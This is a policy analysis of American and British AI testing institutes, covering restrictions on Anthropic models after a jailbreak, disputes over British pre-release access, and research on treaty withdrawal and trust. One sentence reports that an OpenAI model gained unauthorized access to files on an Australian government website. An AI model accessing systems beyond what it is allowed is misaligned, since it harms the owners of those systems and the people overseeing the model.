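CAISI had a much smaller part in the decision. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, none of whom worked at CAISI. The list included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

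The test result that set off the restrictions apparently came from Amazon. Transformer is probably right that CAISI's own evaluations had little influence, though its conclusion relies partly on reporting about private meetings. Fall may have told the decision-makers something useful that never became public.

CAISI could have settled much of the technical argument. It could have given the same hacking tasks to Fable 5 with the jailbreak, to Mythos 5, and to a strong model that the public could already use. If their scores are J, M and B, the share of Mythos 5's additional ability that the jailbreak unlocks is

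r = (J − B) / (M − B)

In an invented example, Mythos 5 solves 80 percent of the tasks and the public model solves 50 percent. If the jailbroken Fable 5 solves 53 percent, it closes a tenth of that gap, so r is 0.1 and Anthropic is right that the jailbreak adds little. If it solves 77 percent, r is 0.9 and the government is right to worry. The tasks would need to cover many kinds of hacking, because a narrow jailbreak could score misleadingly well on a test made up of the few tasks it suits.

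A responsible government wouldn't wait for a full study before restricting a model it thought hackers could use that night. But the restrictions lasted 18 days, long enough for the kind of light, automated testing that UK AISI does, so a comparison like this could have informed the decision to lift them. The reported conditions for lifting them did not include passing a new test, and Zafar found that the Commerce Department had never publicly explained its original concern. Outsiders still can't tell whether the restrictions prevented serious harm or interrupted a useful product for little reason.

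Much less is public about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration delayed its release and then approved it, and Transformer reports that CAISI again played only a peripheral part. No US law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, but the action against Anthropic shows why a company might treat a request to wait as an order.

### CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

Fall resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the Commerce Department official who oversees NIST, became acting director, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The same month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, although a large part of CAISI's work is testing how well models exploit such vulnerabilities.

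Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He also wanted skilled people to join the office for limited periods. Conflict between officials may therefore have harmed CAISI as much as any settled plan to weaken it.

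On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

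The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). If that period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The Force will also review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents. Its charter calls for improvements under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, so the review is unlikely to propose the legal power over developers that CAISI lacks.

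CAISI is still formally part of the Commerce Department. But two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials did not publicly name the office. In a statement to the AP, the White House confirmed that the Force had been formally established but didn't explain how CAISI would work with it.

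Critics of the new arrangement fear officials could change or soften findings to please the AI industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the office more attention and money. The British example gives some support to the second view, since UK AISI's influence seems to come partly from Jade Leung's second job as the prime minister's adviser.

But Leung's role was public, so everyone could take it into account. An informal reporting line leaves less of a record. If a White House official asked CAISI to drop a test or delay a finding, Congress might not know whom to question. A formal link to the White House could give the office most of the benefits of an informal one with less of this risk.

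### Whether test results should stay secret

Huston did not claim in the statement that CAISI's reports had caused any harm, but there are good reasons to keep some results secret. Criminals can learn from a report that describes a working jailbreak how to get past a safeguard before the developer has fixed it. People can learn what to look for from test questions about weapons, and a foreign government can use a detailed comparison to work out which American model is most worth stealing. UK AISI also withholds sensitive findings.

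These reasons apply much more to some details than to others. Knowing that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a hacking benchmark helps a company decide how carefully to restrict the model and lets other researchers check whether the score is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. CAISI could publish scores and methods while withholding jailbreaks and dangerous questions, as Canada's testing institute has recommended.

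The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which the government crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. The comparison supports publishing the overall results, but AI testers have to take more care over the details, because details of an AI test could help someone carry out an attack and a crash report couldn't.

Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately, give it around 90 days to fix it, and then publish. CAISI could do the same with jailbreaks, but this wouldn't work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

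The administration can also argue that elected officials should make the final decisions. Testers can measure how well a model hacks, but they have no special authority to weigh the danger against the cost to businesses or the effect on foreign relations. Unlike Christiano, a president can be voted out. On this view, the White House was entitled to restrict Fable 5 even if CAISI thought the jailbreak was minor, and to lift the restrictions even if CAISI still had doubts.

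This is a good argument for letting politicians decide what to do about a result, but it doesn't justify letting them decide whether anyone else learns about it. Members of Congress are elected too, and they can't judge the restrictions on Anthropic or decide how much money CAISI needs without knowing what its tests found.

Publishing only some test results can mislead people more than publishing none. Suppose an office tests 100 models and finds serious flaws in 20, and officials publish every good report but block half of the bad ones. The public sees 90 reports, 10 of which describe serious flaws, so the share appears to be 11 percent instead of 20. If the office published nothing, the public would at least know that it lacked information. There is no evidence that American officials have filtered reports in this way, but the possibility explains why other governments might want to know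 who approved a report, even if they trust the engineers who wrote it.

### What protects the British findings

UK AISI is part of a ministry, and no special law guarantees its right to publish. Prime Minister Andy Burnham could probably have kept its directors' November letter private.

Britain's ordinary civil service rules offer some protection. The law requires departments to recruit most civil servants on merit and to hold them to a code of honesty and impartiality, so ministers would find it hard to remove an official after four days because of a previous employer. But civil servants must also carry out the government's lawful decisions, which could include a decision not to publish.

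The institute's practices also provide some protection. It preregisters its tests and publishes often, even about its own mistakes. Publishing often makes it easier for others to notice if it stops. CAISI's halt drew attention partly because it had been publishing.

Political incentives may matter more than either. Most of the models that UK AISI tests come from American companies, so a bad result seldom embarrasses a British firm. London-based Google DeepMind is the main exception. The British government has also spent heavily on the institute and benefits when other countries take its work seriously. These incentives could change if Britain came to depend on a few developers for investment or public services, and the institute would then have little legal protection.

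Britain gives its official statistics stronger protection. A 2007 law created an independent statistics authority, whose code lets professional statisticians decide when to release figures, without interference from ministers. A similar rule for AI tests would need exceptions for dangerous details, but it would stop ministers from delaying a report because its conclusion was inconvenient.

American companies have also asked for clearer rules. OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Both companies have an interest in such rules, because a developer can plan a release more easily around a technical office it knows than around security officials who might stop it without explanation. Predictable rules would also help the public, as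 long as the office could still report results that the companies disliked.

The bill to write CAISI into law would make the office harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop a president from replacing its director or blocking a report. Congress could also require CAISI to publish the main results of each evaluation within a fixed time. Officials who withheld anything would have to give the responsible committees the full report and a written reason. This would keep dangerous details secret and leave decisions about models with elected officials, while letting Congress see what the testers had told those officials.

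## What the United States has left, declined and kept

Since January 2025 the United States has left dozens of international organizations and declined to endorse two prominent international documents on AI. It has stayed in both arrangements under which it tests AI models with other governments, but cooperation on testing broke down for a time in September 2026, after the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from British testers.

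People use "withdrawal" when a government leaves an organization, refuses to sign something new, remains a member but does less, or discourages its companies from working with a foreign government office.

| Date | Agreement or body | What the United States did | Bearing on AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | World Health Organization, Paris Agreement on climate | Began leaving both | None |
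| February 2025 | Statement of the Paris AI summit | Did not sign, nor did Britain | Slight |
| January 2026 | 66 international organizations | Announced its exit | None directly, though several dealt with cybersecurity |
| January 2026 | Open Government Partnership | Left | None directly |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Did not endorse it | Indirect, because the report draws on test results |
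| Since April 2024 | Partnership between the American and British institutes | Kept working with Britain, most visibly in July 2026 | Direct |
| Since November 2024 | International Network | Remained a member and hosted the December 2025 meeting | Direct |
| September to October 2026 | Britain's voluntary access to American models | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models, then reportedly changed its mind | Direct |

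### The organizations it left

President Trump announced on January 7, 2026 that the United States would leave 66 organizations, most of them backed by the United Nations. The White House called them "wasteful, ineffective, or harmful", according to Semafor's *US withdraws from key UN climate treaty and 65 other groups* (2026). FedScoop's *Trump administration withdraws U.S. from global open government initiative* reported that several work on cybersecurity. One, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, helps countries improve their defenses against hacking.

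The United States left 66 organizations, none of which tests frontier models. Its withdrawal from the cybersecurity groups may leave American officials with fewer contacts who could tell them about AI-assisted attacks abroad, but CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 together six months later.

Later in January the United States also left the Open Government Partnership, which it had helped found in 2011. Edward Forst, who ran the federal agency that handled the membership, called participation "at best ineffective" and implied that the partnership was trying to erode American sovereignty. An official could make the same complaint about a network in which foreign governments help decide how to test American models. NIST may have had such complaints in mind when it presented the International Network as a way to promote American values.

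### The documents it declined to endorse

About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government had nearly the opposite objection, saying the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

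A refusal to sign is therefore a poor guide to a country's position on testing. Britain declined and went on to run the best-funded testing body in the world. China signed but does not belong to the International Network. The statement did not set up any tests, so refusing to sign it did not weaken the testing bodies.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The United States took part in the first edition, published in January 2025, but did not endorse the second, published in February 2026. American researchers can still contribute to the report, and anyone can read it. But without the endorsement, other governments no longer have a sign that the United States accepts the same summary of the evidence as they do, including evidence from British tests.

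### The arrangements it kept

In Parliament on January 29, three weeks after Trump announced the 66 exits, the British government still listed the United States among the International Network's members (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). NIST published the Network's areas of consensus the following month. The United States has not publicly announced since then that it is leaving, but its latest known contributions predate the September dispute.

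The partnership with Britain also appears to be continuing in practice. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that in August 2024 the American institute said it would work with the British one when giving the two companies feedback on the safety of their models. Two years later the White House asked the same companies not to share their new models with the British institute. The arrangement was never legally binding, so the White House could make this request without breaking the partnership.

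### Mythos 5.1

UK AISI had been among the first to test Anthropic's strongest models. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to models with strong hacking abilities. UK AISI did not receive it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

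Anthropic gave no reason for the decision. Its announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the American government to widen access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but could not confirm it, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story (*Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*). Officials worried that UK AISI might stop getting the most advanced models altogether. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest AI models could affect Britain.

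In public the government was calmer. The Cabinet Office replied to the reports by pointing out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, made the same point in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, and added that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", Kelly reported.

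De Zoete's explanation suggests that Anthropic had not singled Britain out. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was worse off, since it also lacked Mythos 5.1 and had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. But Britain was used to getting an exemption when a developer restricted a model to Americans, as it had with Mythos Preview in April, and it did not get one for Mythos 5.1.

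### The White House request

On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied.

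Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met Trump the day of the launches. He was in New York that week, asking other leaders at the United Nations to support a leading role for UK AISI.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is likely but unproven. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far, and it isn't publicly known whether the request came before September 1. Anthropic might also have kept its next model inside the United States without being asked, because the June export restrictions had already led it to turn off two models for everyone.

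The request was part of a wider effort to control early access, which affected American organizations too. In June the same White House office and the president's science office had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials later began approving the lists of organizations that could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models early, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House said taking part was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

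This history makes it less likely that the White House was acting out of hostility to UK AISI in particular. It seems to have wanted to decide who outside the developers saw a powerful model first, whether British or American.

### The American argument and the British reply

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to review new models and make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" from American companies.

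The argument has some merit. A model skilled at finding software flaws might find some in American government systems, and officials would want to fix them before more people could use the model. Testers also often receive versions with the safeguards turned off, so a leak or a careless test could do more harm than ordinary use. The White House could have cited UK AISI's July incident on the live internet, but there is no sign that it did.

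Only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That would be consistent with the official's claim about every new model if American officials had finished testing GPT-6 Astra before the British began. The policy, as the official described it, was that the United States should go first, which didn't rule out later British tests.

Going first can still leave the second tester very little time. The White House's August framework reportedly asks for models 30 days before release. If Britain has to wait for an American review that takes r days, it has

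30 − r

days left before the launch. UK AISI's automated tests take one to two weeks, and examining the results by hand takes about as long again. An American review of three weeks would leave nine days. That is enough for a quick round of automated tests but not for the manual work, which is where testers find many of the problems. If the review took the full 30 days, Britain could test before release only if the company delayed the launch.

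The British government did not dispute America's right to review its own companies' models. It replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. Officials played down the effect of the request and said the two governments were working closely together.

A stronger reply is that UK AISI has more staff and money than CAISI, so a rule that makes Britain wait keeps the better-equipped tester away from a model when its developer could most easily fix it. Ministers may have preferred not to say this in public. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, made part of this argument after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI.

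The two offices could avoid most of the conflict by testing at the same time. British staff could work on a model held on American computers, under American security rules, and report any serious flaw to both governments at once. This would deal with the risk of leaks, and the two offices have worked on the same model before. It would not satisfy an official who wanted no foreigner to see the model before American agencies had fixed their systems.

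### The reversal and the tests since

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times carried a Reuters summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He attributed this to weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, including a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The Telegraph had credited Narayan's lobbying.

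Narayan said the government had worked to "retain" access, suggesting that Britain had never lost it. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. The 17 days often given as the length of the dispute is only the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph published its story.

Gemini 4 Argon is also weak evidence that the dispute was over, because Google made it and the request Politico described went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The British tests still show that UK AISI could get a restricted American model in October, since Google had planned to limit the model to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. Narayan did not name any of the others.

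| Model | Launch in 2026 | What is known of UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Before launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | None before launch, none confirmed since |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Reportedly withheld, no later test confirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly withheld, no later test confirmed |
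| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, to selected users | Testing under way by October 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | Results published December 1 |

A dash means that no date is given.

Better evidence came on December 1, when UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range. OpenAI had given the institute a new model with its cyber safeguards turned off, which showed a high degree of trust. The results covered only OpenAI's models, but AISI said in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expected to test other companies' frontier models.

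That sentence doesn't prove that Anthropic was still withholding its models. The institute may have been testing them in other ways, or may not yet have had time to run them on its newest range. The British government also tends not to disclose which models it has tested. When a member of Parliament asked in January which recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta the institute had tested before release, Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The policy protects companies' launch plans, but it also means the public usually can't tell whether a developer has refused testing.

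A yearly list of the models that UK AISI had tested before release would solve most of this problem. If the list were published some months late, it would reveal little about any company's plans. A developer that had stopped cooperating would be missing from it.

### Depending on voluntary access

Britain can test American models only if the developer wants the test and the White House allows it, or at least does not object. UK AISI spent three years earning developers' trust. De Zoete wrote to Byrne that these "trusted relationships" let the institute test models that represented jumps in ability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. But good relations with Anthropic were of little use if the company was following a request from its own government.

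Narayan seemed to accept this. Asked how long the new access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, was much more pessimistic. He called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and said any British strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a group of foreign institutes that need early access to American models can look to it like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal counts against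 the simplest version of his prediction, but his two-year period is far from over.

Others want Britain to make testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". But compulsion would be hard to apply in a case like this one. The EU's AI Office can demand access mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organizations in the United States. A similar British law would probably not have covered the model either, and a law covering models kept entirely in America would be very difficult to enforce.

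Researchers at the University of Surrey have proposed that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. They also want Britain to add the loss of frontier AI to its national risk register. Their paper responded to the June export restrictions, but a guarantee between governments would fit the September dispute even better, because the obstacle then was an official request. The partnership between the British and American institutes already includes plans to share access to models, so a guarantee would need firmer terms. For example, the United States could promise to finish its review within ten days, or to let British staff join it.

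Such a promise would come with conditions. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested on X that Britain might get software earlier if it stopped being "the global leader in censorship", by which he meant its regulation of online speech. No official is known to have made this demand. But once governments negotiate access, either side can tie it to an unrelated dispute, which is harder when a developer and a testing office deal with each other directly.

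Building more technology at home is slower. The British government told the Lords in June that it was investing £1.6 billion in national AI capability, £500 million of it directly in British AI companies and the rest in hardware. The total is about 24 times UK AISI's yearly budget, but it's unlikely to produce a rival to the strongest American models soon. Even if it did, UK AISI would still need to test the American models that British hospitals and banks were using. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Narayan said that if the state could not control the technologies the country depended on, neither could the people it represented.

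The dispute also gives a rough idea of what Britain has to bargain with. The White House changed its position within weeks, without any publicly known threat of legislation. British testers find flaws that American companies want to fix, and a good British report helps those companies sell abroad. Those benefits may have mattered more than the lobbying, but only the people who took part in the talks know whether they did.

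### Whether the dispute changed anyone's trust

This episode is the closest thing so far to a test of what happens to trust when a country pulls back from cooperation on AI testing. It's a poor test, mainly because the dispute was about access to models, and nobody asked Britain to accept an American result it doubted.

Britain would have wanted to test Mythos 5.1 even if it trusted CAISI completely. Suppose CAISI finds a share c of a model's serious flaws and UK AISI finds a share a, and that each office's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other has found it. Together they find

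1 − (1 − c)(1 − a)

In a hypothetical example, CAISI finds 40 percent of a model's flaws, UK AISI finds 60 percent, and together they find 76 percent. British testers would therefore add a great deal even to an honest American review, so British alarm at losing the model is not evidence that British officials thought CAISI's work was biased.

If British officials did come to trust American testing less that autumn, any of several other developments could have been the reason. The US government had restricted Anthropic's models in June, and CAISI had stopped publishing most of its assessments. In the week of the Politico report, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorized access to files on a government website.

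Public statements are not much help. Narayan described the relationship with the United States as long-standing and built on trust, but as a minister he had just recovered something valuable and wanted to keep it. The anonymous officials who told the Financial Times about their fears also had an interest, since a story could put pressure on Anthropic.

Other governments had also complained. After the June restrictions, the European Commission said that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners. In August, CEPA, a think tank on European and American policy, argued in *Britain sets AI safety standards* that governments did not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. This was CEPA's opinion, and it had not surveyed governments. If it is right, CAISI's silence may do more harm to trust than the request about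 Britain did, because the silence affects every country that uses American models.

### Rival groupings and the dialogue with China

The United States has also been building its own partnerships, mostly on trade and technology. It launched Pax Silica in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and the minerals needed to make them. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a joint statement on an American-led AI Opportunity Partnership. They included Japan, South Korea and Australia, which all belong to the International Network. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization the following month.

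By August the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to a Korean article based on a Reuters report (박, 2026, *美, 한국 등 35개국에 "中 AI 진영과 양다리 안돼"*). Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organization. The department had not yet sent the letter and could still change it.

The draft, as reported, covered membership and supply chains and did not mention testing, but it could still affect testing indirectly. A country that has to choose a side to secure its chip supply may hesitate to let its institute work with the other side's researchers, even on harmless topics such as how to grade answers in Swahili.

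The division matters less than it might seem for testing the models themselves, at least while Chinese companies keep releasing their weights. CAISI and UK AISI could test Kimi K3 without the Chinese government's help. Most leading American models are closed, so a tester in the Chinese camp can usually test them only after release, as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, American and British testers would face the same limits with Chinese models.

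Britain has tried to keep links with both the United States and China. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits UK AISI with keeping Britain in touch with both countries as they develop more powerful agents, but describes its path as delicate. Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" and to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to promote a single set of global principles and standards for AI. Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

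Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. After he met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither amounts to joint testing. An incident channel requires much less trust than a joint test, because a government warned by a rival can check its own networks without believing anything the rival has published about its models. Over time, the two governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, and their testers would be the obvious people to define it.

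## What studies of treaty withdrawal and public opinion say about trust

No study appears to have measured how leaving an international agreement changes other countries' trust in a government's AI tests. Researchers would have to ask officials how much they trusted CAISI's results before and after an exit, then compare their answers with those of officials from countries the exit did not affect. The nearest evidence comes from research on withdrawal from treaties unrelated to AI, and from opinion polls about AI that do not cover withdrawal.

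### How leaving could lower trust

When a country withdraws, its partners can lose the chance to check results. For example, they could lose the exchanges of code and transcripts that explained why Singapore's and CAISI's scores differed in the International Network's pilot.

Partners may also decide that the country's other promises are weaker than they had thought. If the United States offered to warn Britain about any dangerous flaw it found, and Britain cut back its own testing as a result, Britain would be relying on that offer to last. It could reasonably look at how long earlier American commitments had lasted.

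Suspicion about motives is harder to remove. If a government leaves organizations because they don't serve its interests, foreign officials may suspect that it also handles test results according to its interests. Even if they respected the engineers who ran a test, they might wonder whether the government would publish a bad result about a domestic company during a trade negotiation.

### Why trust might survive

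Technical staff can keep working together after a government leaves other bodies, as CAISI and UK AISI did on Kimi K3. Overlapping agreements also help. Peinhardt and Wellhausen found that states leaving investment treaties kept most of their legal protections because other treaties also provided them (cited in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*). The British and American offices have their own partnership as well as the Network, so they could keep cooperating if either arrangement ended.

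A government also gives up almost nothing by signing a non-binding statement, so its signature is weak evidence of how it will behave. A refusal to sign, like Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement, is weak evidence too.

### What a passing result is worth to a doubtful partner

Suppose a partner government thinks a new American model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. An honest tester catches 80 percent of dangerous models and passes every safe one. A captured tester, meaning one whose findings a developer or politician controls, passes everything. The American office passes the model. The chance that it is dangerous is now

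d(1 − ch) / [d(1 − ch) + (1 − d)]

where d is the partner's first estimate of the danger, c is the share of dangerous models that an honest tester catches, and h is the partner's confidence that the tester is honest.

| Partner's confidence that the American tester is honest | Chance of danger after an American pass | Chance after the model also passes the partner's own test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
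| 90% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 13% | 2.9% |
| 0% | 20% | 4.8% |

If the partner is sure the tester is captured, the estimate stays at 20 percent, because the tester would have passed the model anyway.

The last column assumes that the partner's own testers are honest, catch 80 percent of dangerous models and don't tend to miss the same ones as the Americans. A partner that can test the model but believes nothing the Americans report is left with a 4.8 percent chance that the model is dangerous, compared with 6.5 percent for a partner that is 90 percent sure of the Americans but can't test it. Losing access to models, as Britain briefly did in September 2026, can therefore do more harm than losing trust. Real testers often miss the same flaws, so a second test helps less in practice than in the table.

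Some losses of trust would not change any decision. If the partner lets its hospitals use a model only when the chance of danger is below 10 percent, it has to be about 70 percent sure that the tester is honest. A fall in confidence from 90 to 75 percent would not affect the hospitals, but a fall from 75 to 60 percent would stop them from using the model.

A captured tester in this example never fails a model, so the partner should believe any failing result. A failing result is weaker evidence if the tester might be serving a national interest by failing every foreign model. Suppose the tester fails a Chinese model that the partner thought had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The partner should raise its estimate to 67 percent if it is 90 percent sure that the tester is honest, but only to 31 percent if it is 50 percent sure. CAISI's favorable findings about some Chinese models help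 its credibility here, because a tester that failed every foreign model would not have published them.

The same arithmetic shows how much a government's refusal to sign a statement like the one in Paris should matter. Suppose 40 percent of governments with honest testers would refuse, and 50 percent of those with captured testers would. A partner that was 90 percent sure that the tester was honest should be 88 percent sure after a refusal, and the chance that an AI system is dangerous after passing the test rises only from 6.5 to 6.9 percent.

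If a government stops its testing office from publishing, that could be much stronger evidence that its testers are captured. Suppose 10 percent of governments with honest testers would do this, compared with 50 percent of those with captured testers. The partner's confidence that the testers are honest should then fall from 90 to 64 percent. The danger after a pass would be 10.8 percent, which is too high for the hospitals. These figures are invented, but they show why a foreign government might reasonably care more about CAISI's missing reports than about an unsigned declaration.

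### What happens after a country leaves a treaty

The best statistical evidence comes from *Damaged Relations* (2023), by the political scientist Averell Schmidt. He collected the ratifications and withdrawals that the United Nations registered for 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times, and on 572 occasions a state left while others stayed. Because one exit can prompt another, Schmidt concentrated on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

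For each withdrawal, Schmidt compared the treaty's remaining members with states that had never joined. He matched the two groups on their trade, power, level of democracy and past cooperation with the departing state. He then counted how often each group ratified other treaties to which the departing state already belonged.

This method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. In Schmidt's simplified illustration, members average 1.5 such ratifications before the exit and 0.5 after it, while non-members go from 1 to 0.5. The estimated effect is

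(0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1) = −0.5

or one fewer ratification for every two members. Subtracting the non-members' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general decline in treaty-making.

In the real data, after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with it over seven years, relative to non-members. The reduction was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and reached 9.8 percent after four years. For a typical treaty with about 25 members, this meant about 339 ratifications over the seven years instead of the 368 expected without the exit.

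Schmidt also tested whether the exit was only a symptom of a change in the departing state's politics or interests. Cooperation should then have started to fall before the exit, but he found no significant drop when he moved the exit two years earlier in his calculations. He also tested whether the exit gave the state a bad reputation everywhere. Non-members should then have reduced their cooperation too, since exits are public, but they did not. Schmidt concludes that governments react mainly to broken promises made to them. Non-members have less to complain about, because states are generally free to leave treaties and a state that leaves openly isn't cheating.

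The effect was larger when the departing state was a major power, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the state left an international organization. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment, while exits from human rights and environmental treaties had less effect on other areas.

Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so Schmidt added a case study of France, which in 1966 left a NATO agreement on the status of allied troops. President Charles de Gaulle had long promised to leave, and US President Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials to avoid reprisals. Senior American and West German officials still pushed for harsher terms to punish France. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for several years, but by 1972 the number had returned to its earlier level.

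Ratifying a treaty is a poor measure of trust in a test, because a government angry at another country can refuse to join treaties with it and still believe its scientists. The UN registry also omits states that stop complying without formally withdrawing. It includes many trivial exits, so the average effect of an important exit is probably larger than 7.9 percent. Some members may have reacted strongly because the treaty mattered more to them, and matching can't fully correct for this.

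Schmidt's argument also doesn't apply to AI testing, because it covers formal public agreements and excludes informal cooperation. The United States hasn't left the International Network, and it never signed the Paris statement, so it broke no promise to the countries that did. If Schmidt is right about why states react, the September dispute should have affected Britain's trust more than the trust of countries that weren't involved.

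Even if his average applied to joint AI tests, the drop would be too small to detect, because countries that would otherwise have run twelve tests over seven years would run eleven.

In later work, Schmidt finds that withdrawal speeds up reform of the treaty a country leaves, because the remaining members have to adapt, but slows reform of other treaties by damaging relations. If the United States left the Network, the other nine members might agree on testing standards sooner but find it harder to get American support for them elsewhere.

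### Exits from international organizations

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have assembled the largest record of exits from international organizations. It contains 488 cases between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were voluntary withdrawals and the rest suspensions. They write in Good Authority, a political science publication, that they count only organizations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. The International Network has no founding treaty, so an American exit from it would not appear in the data.

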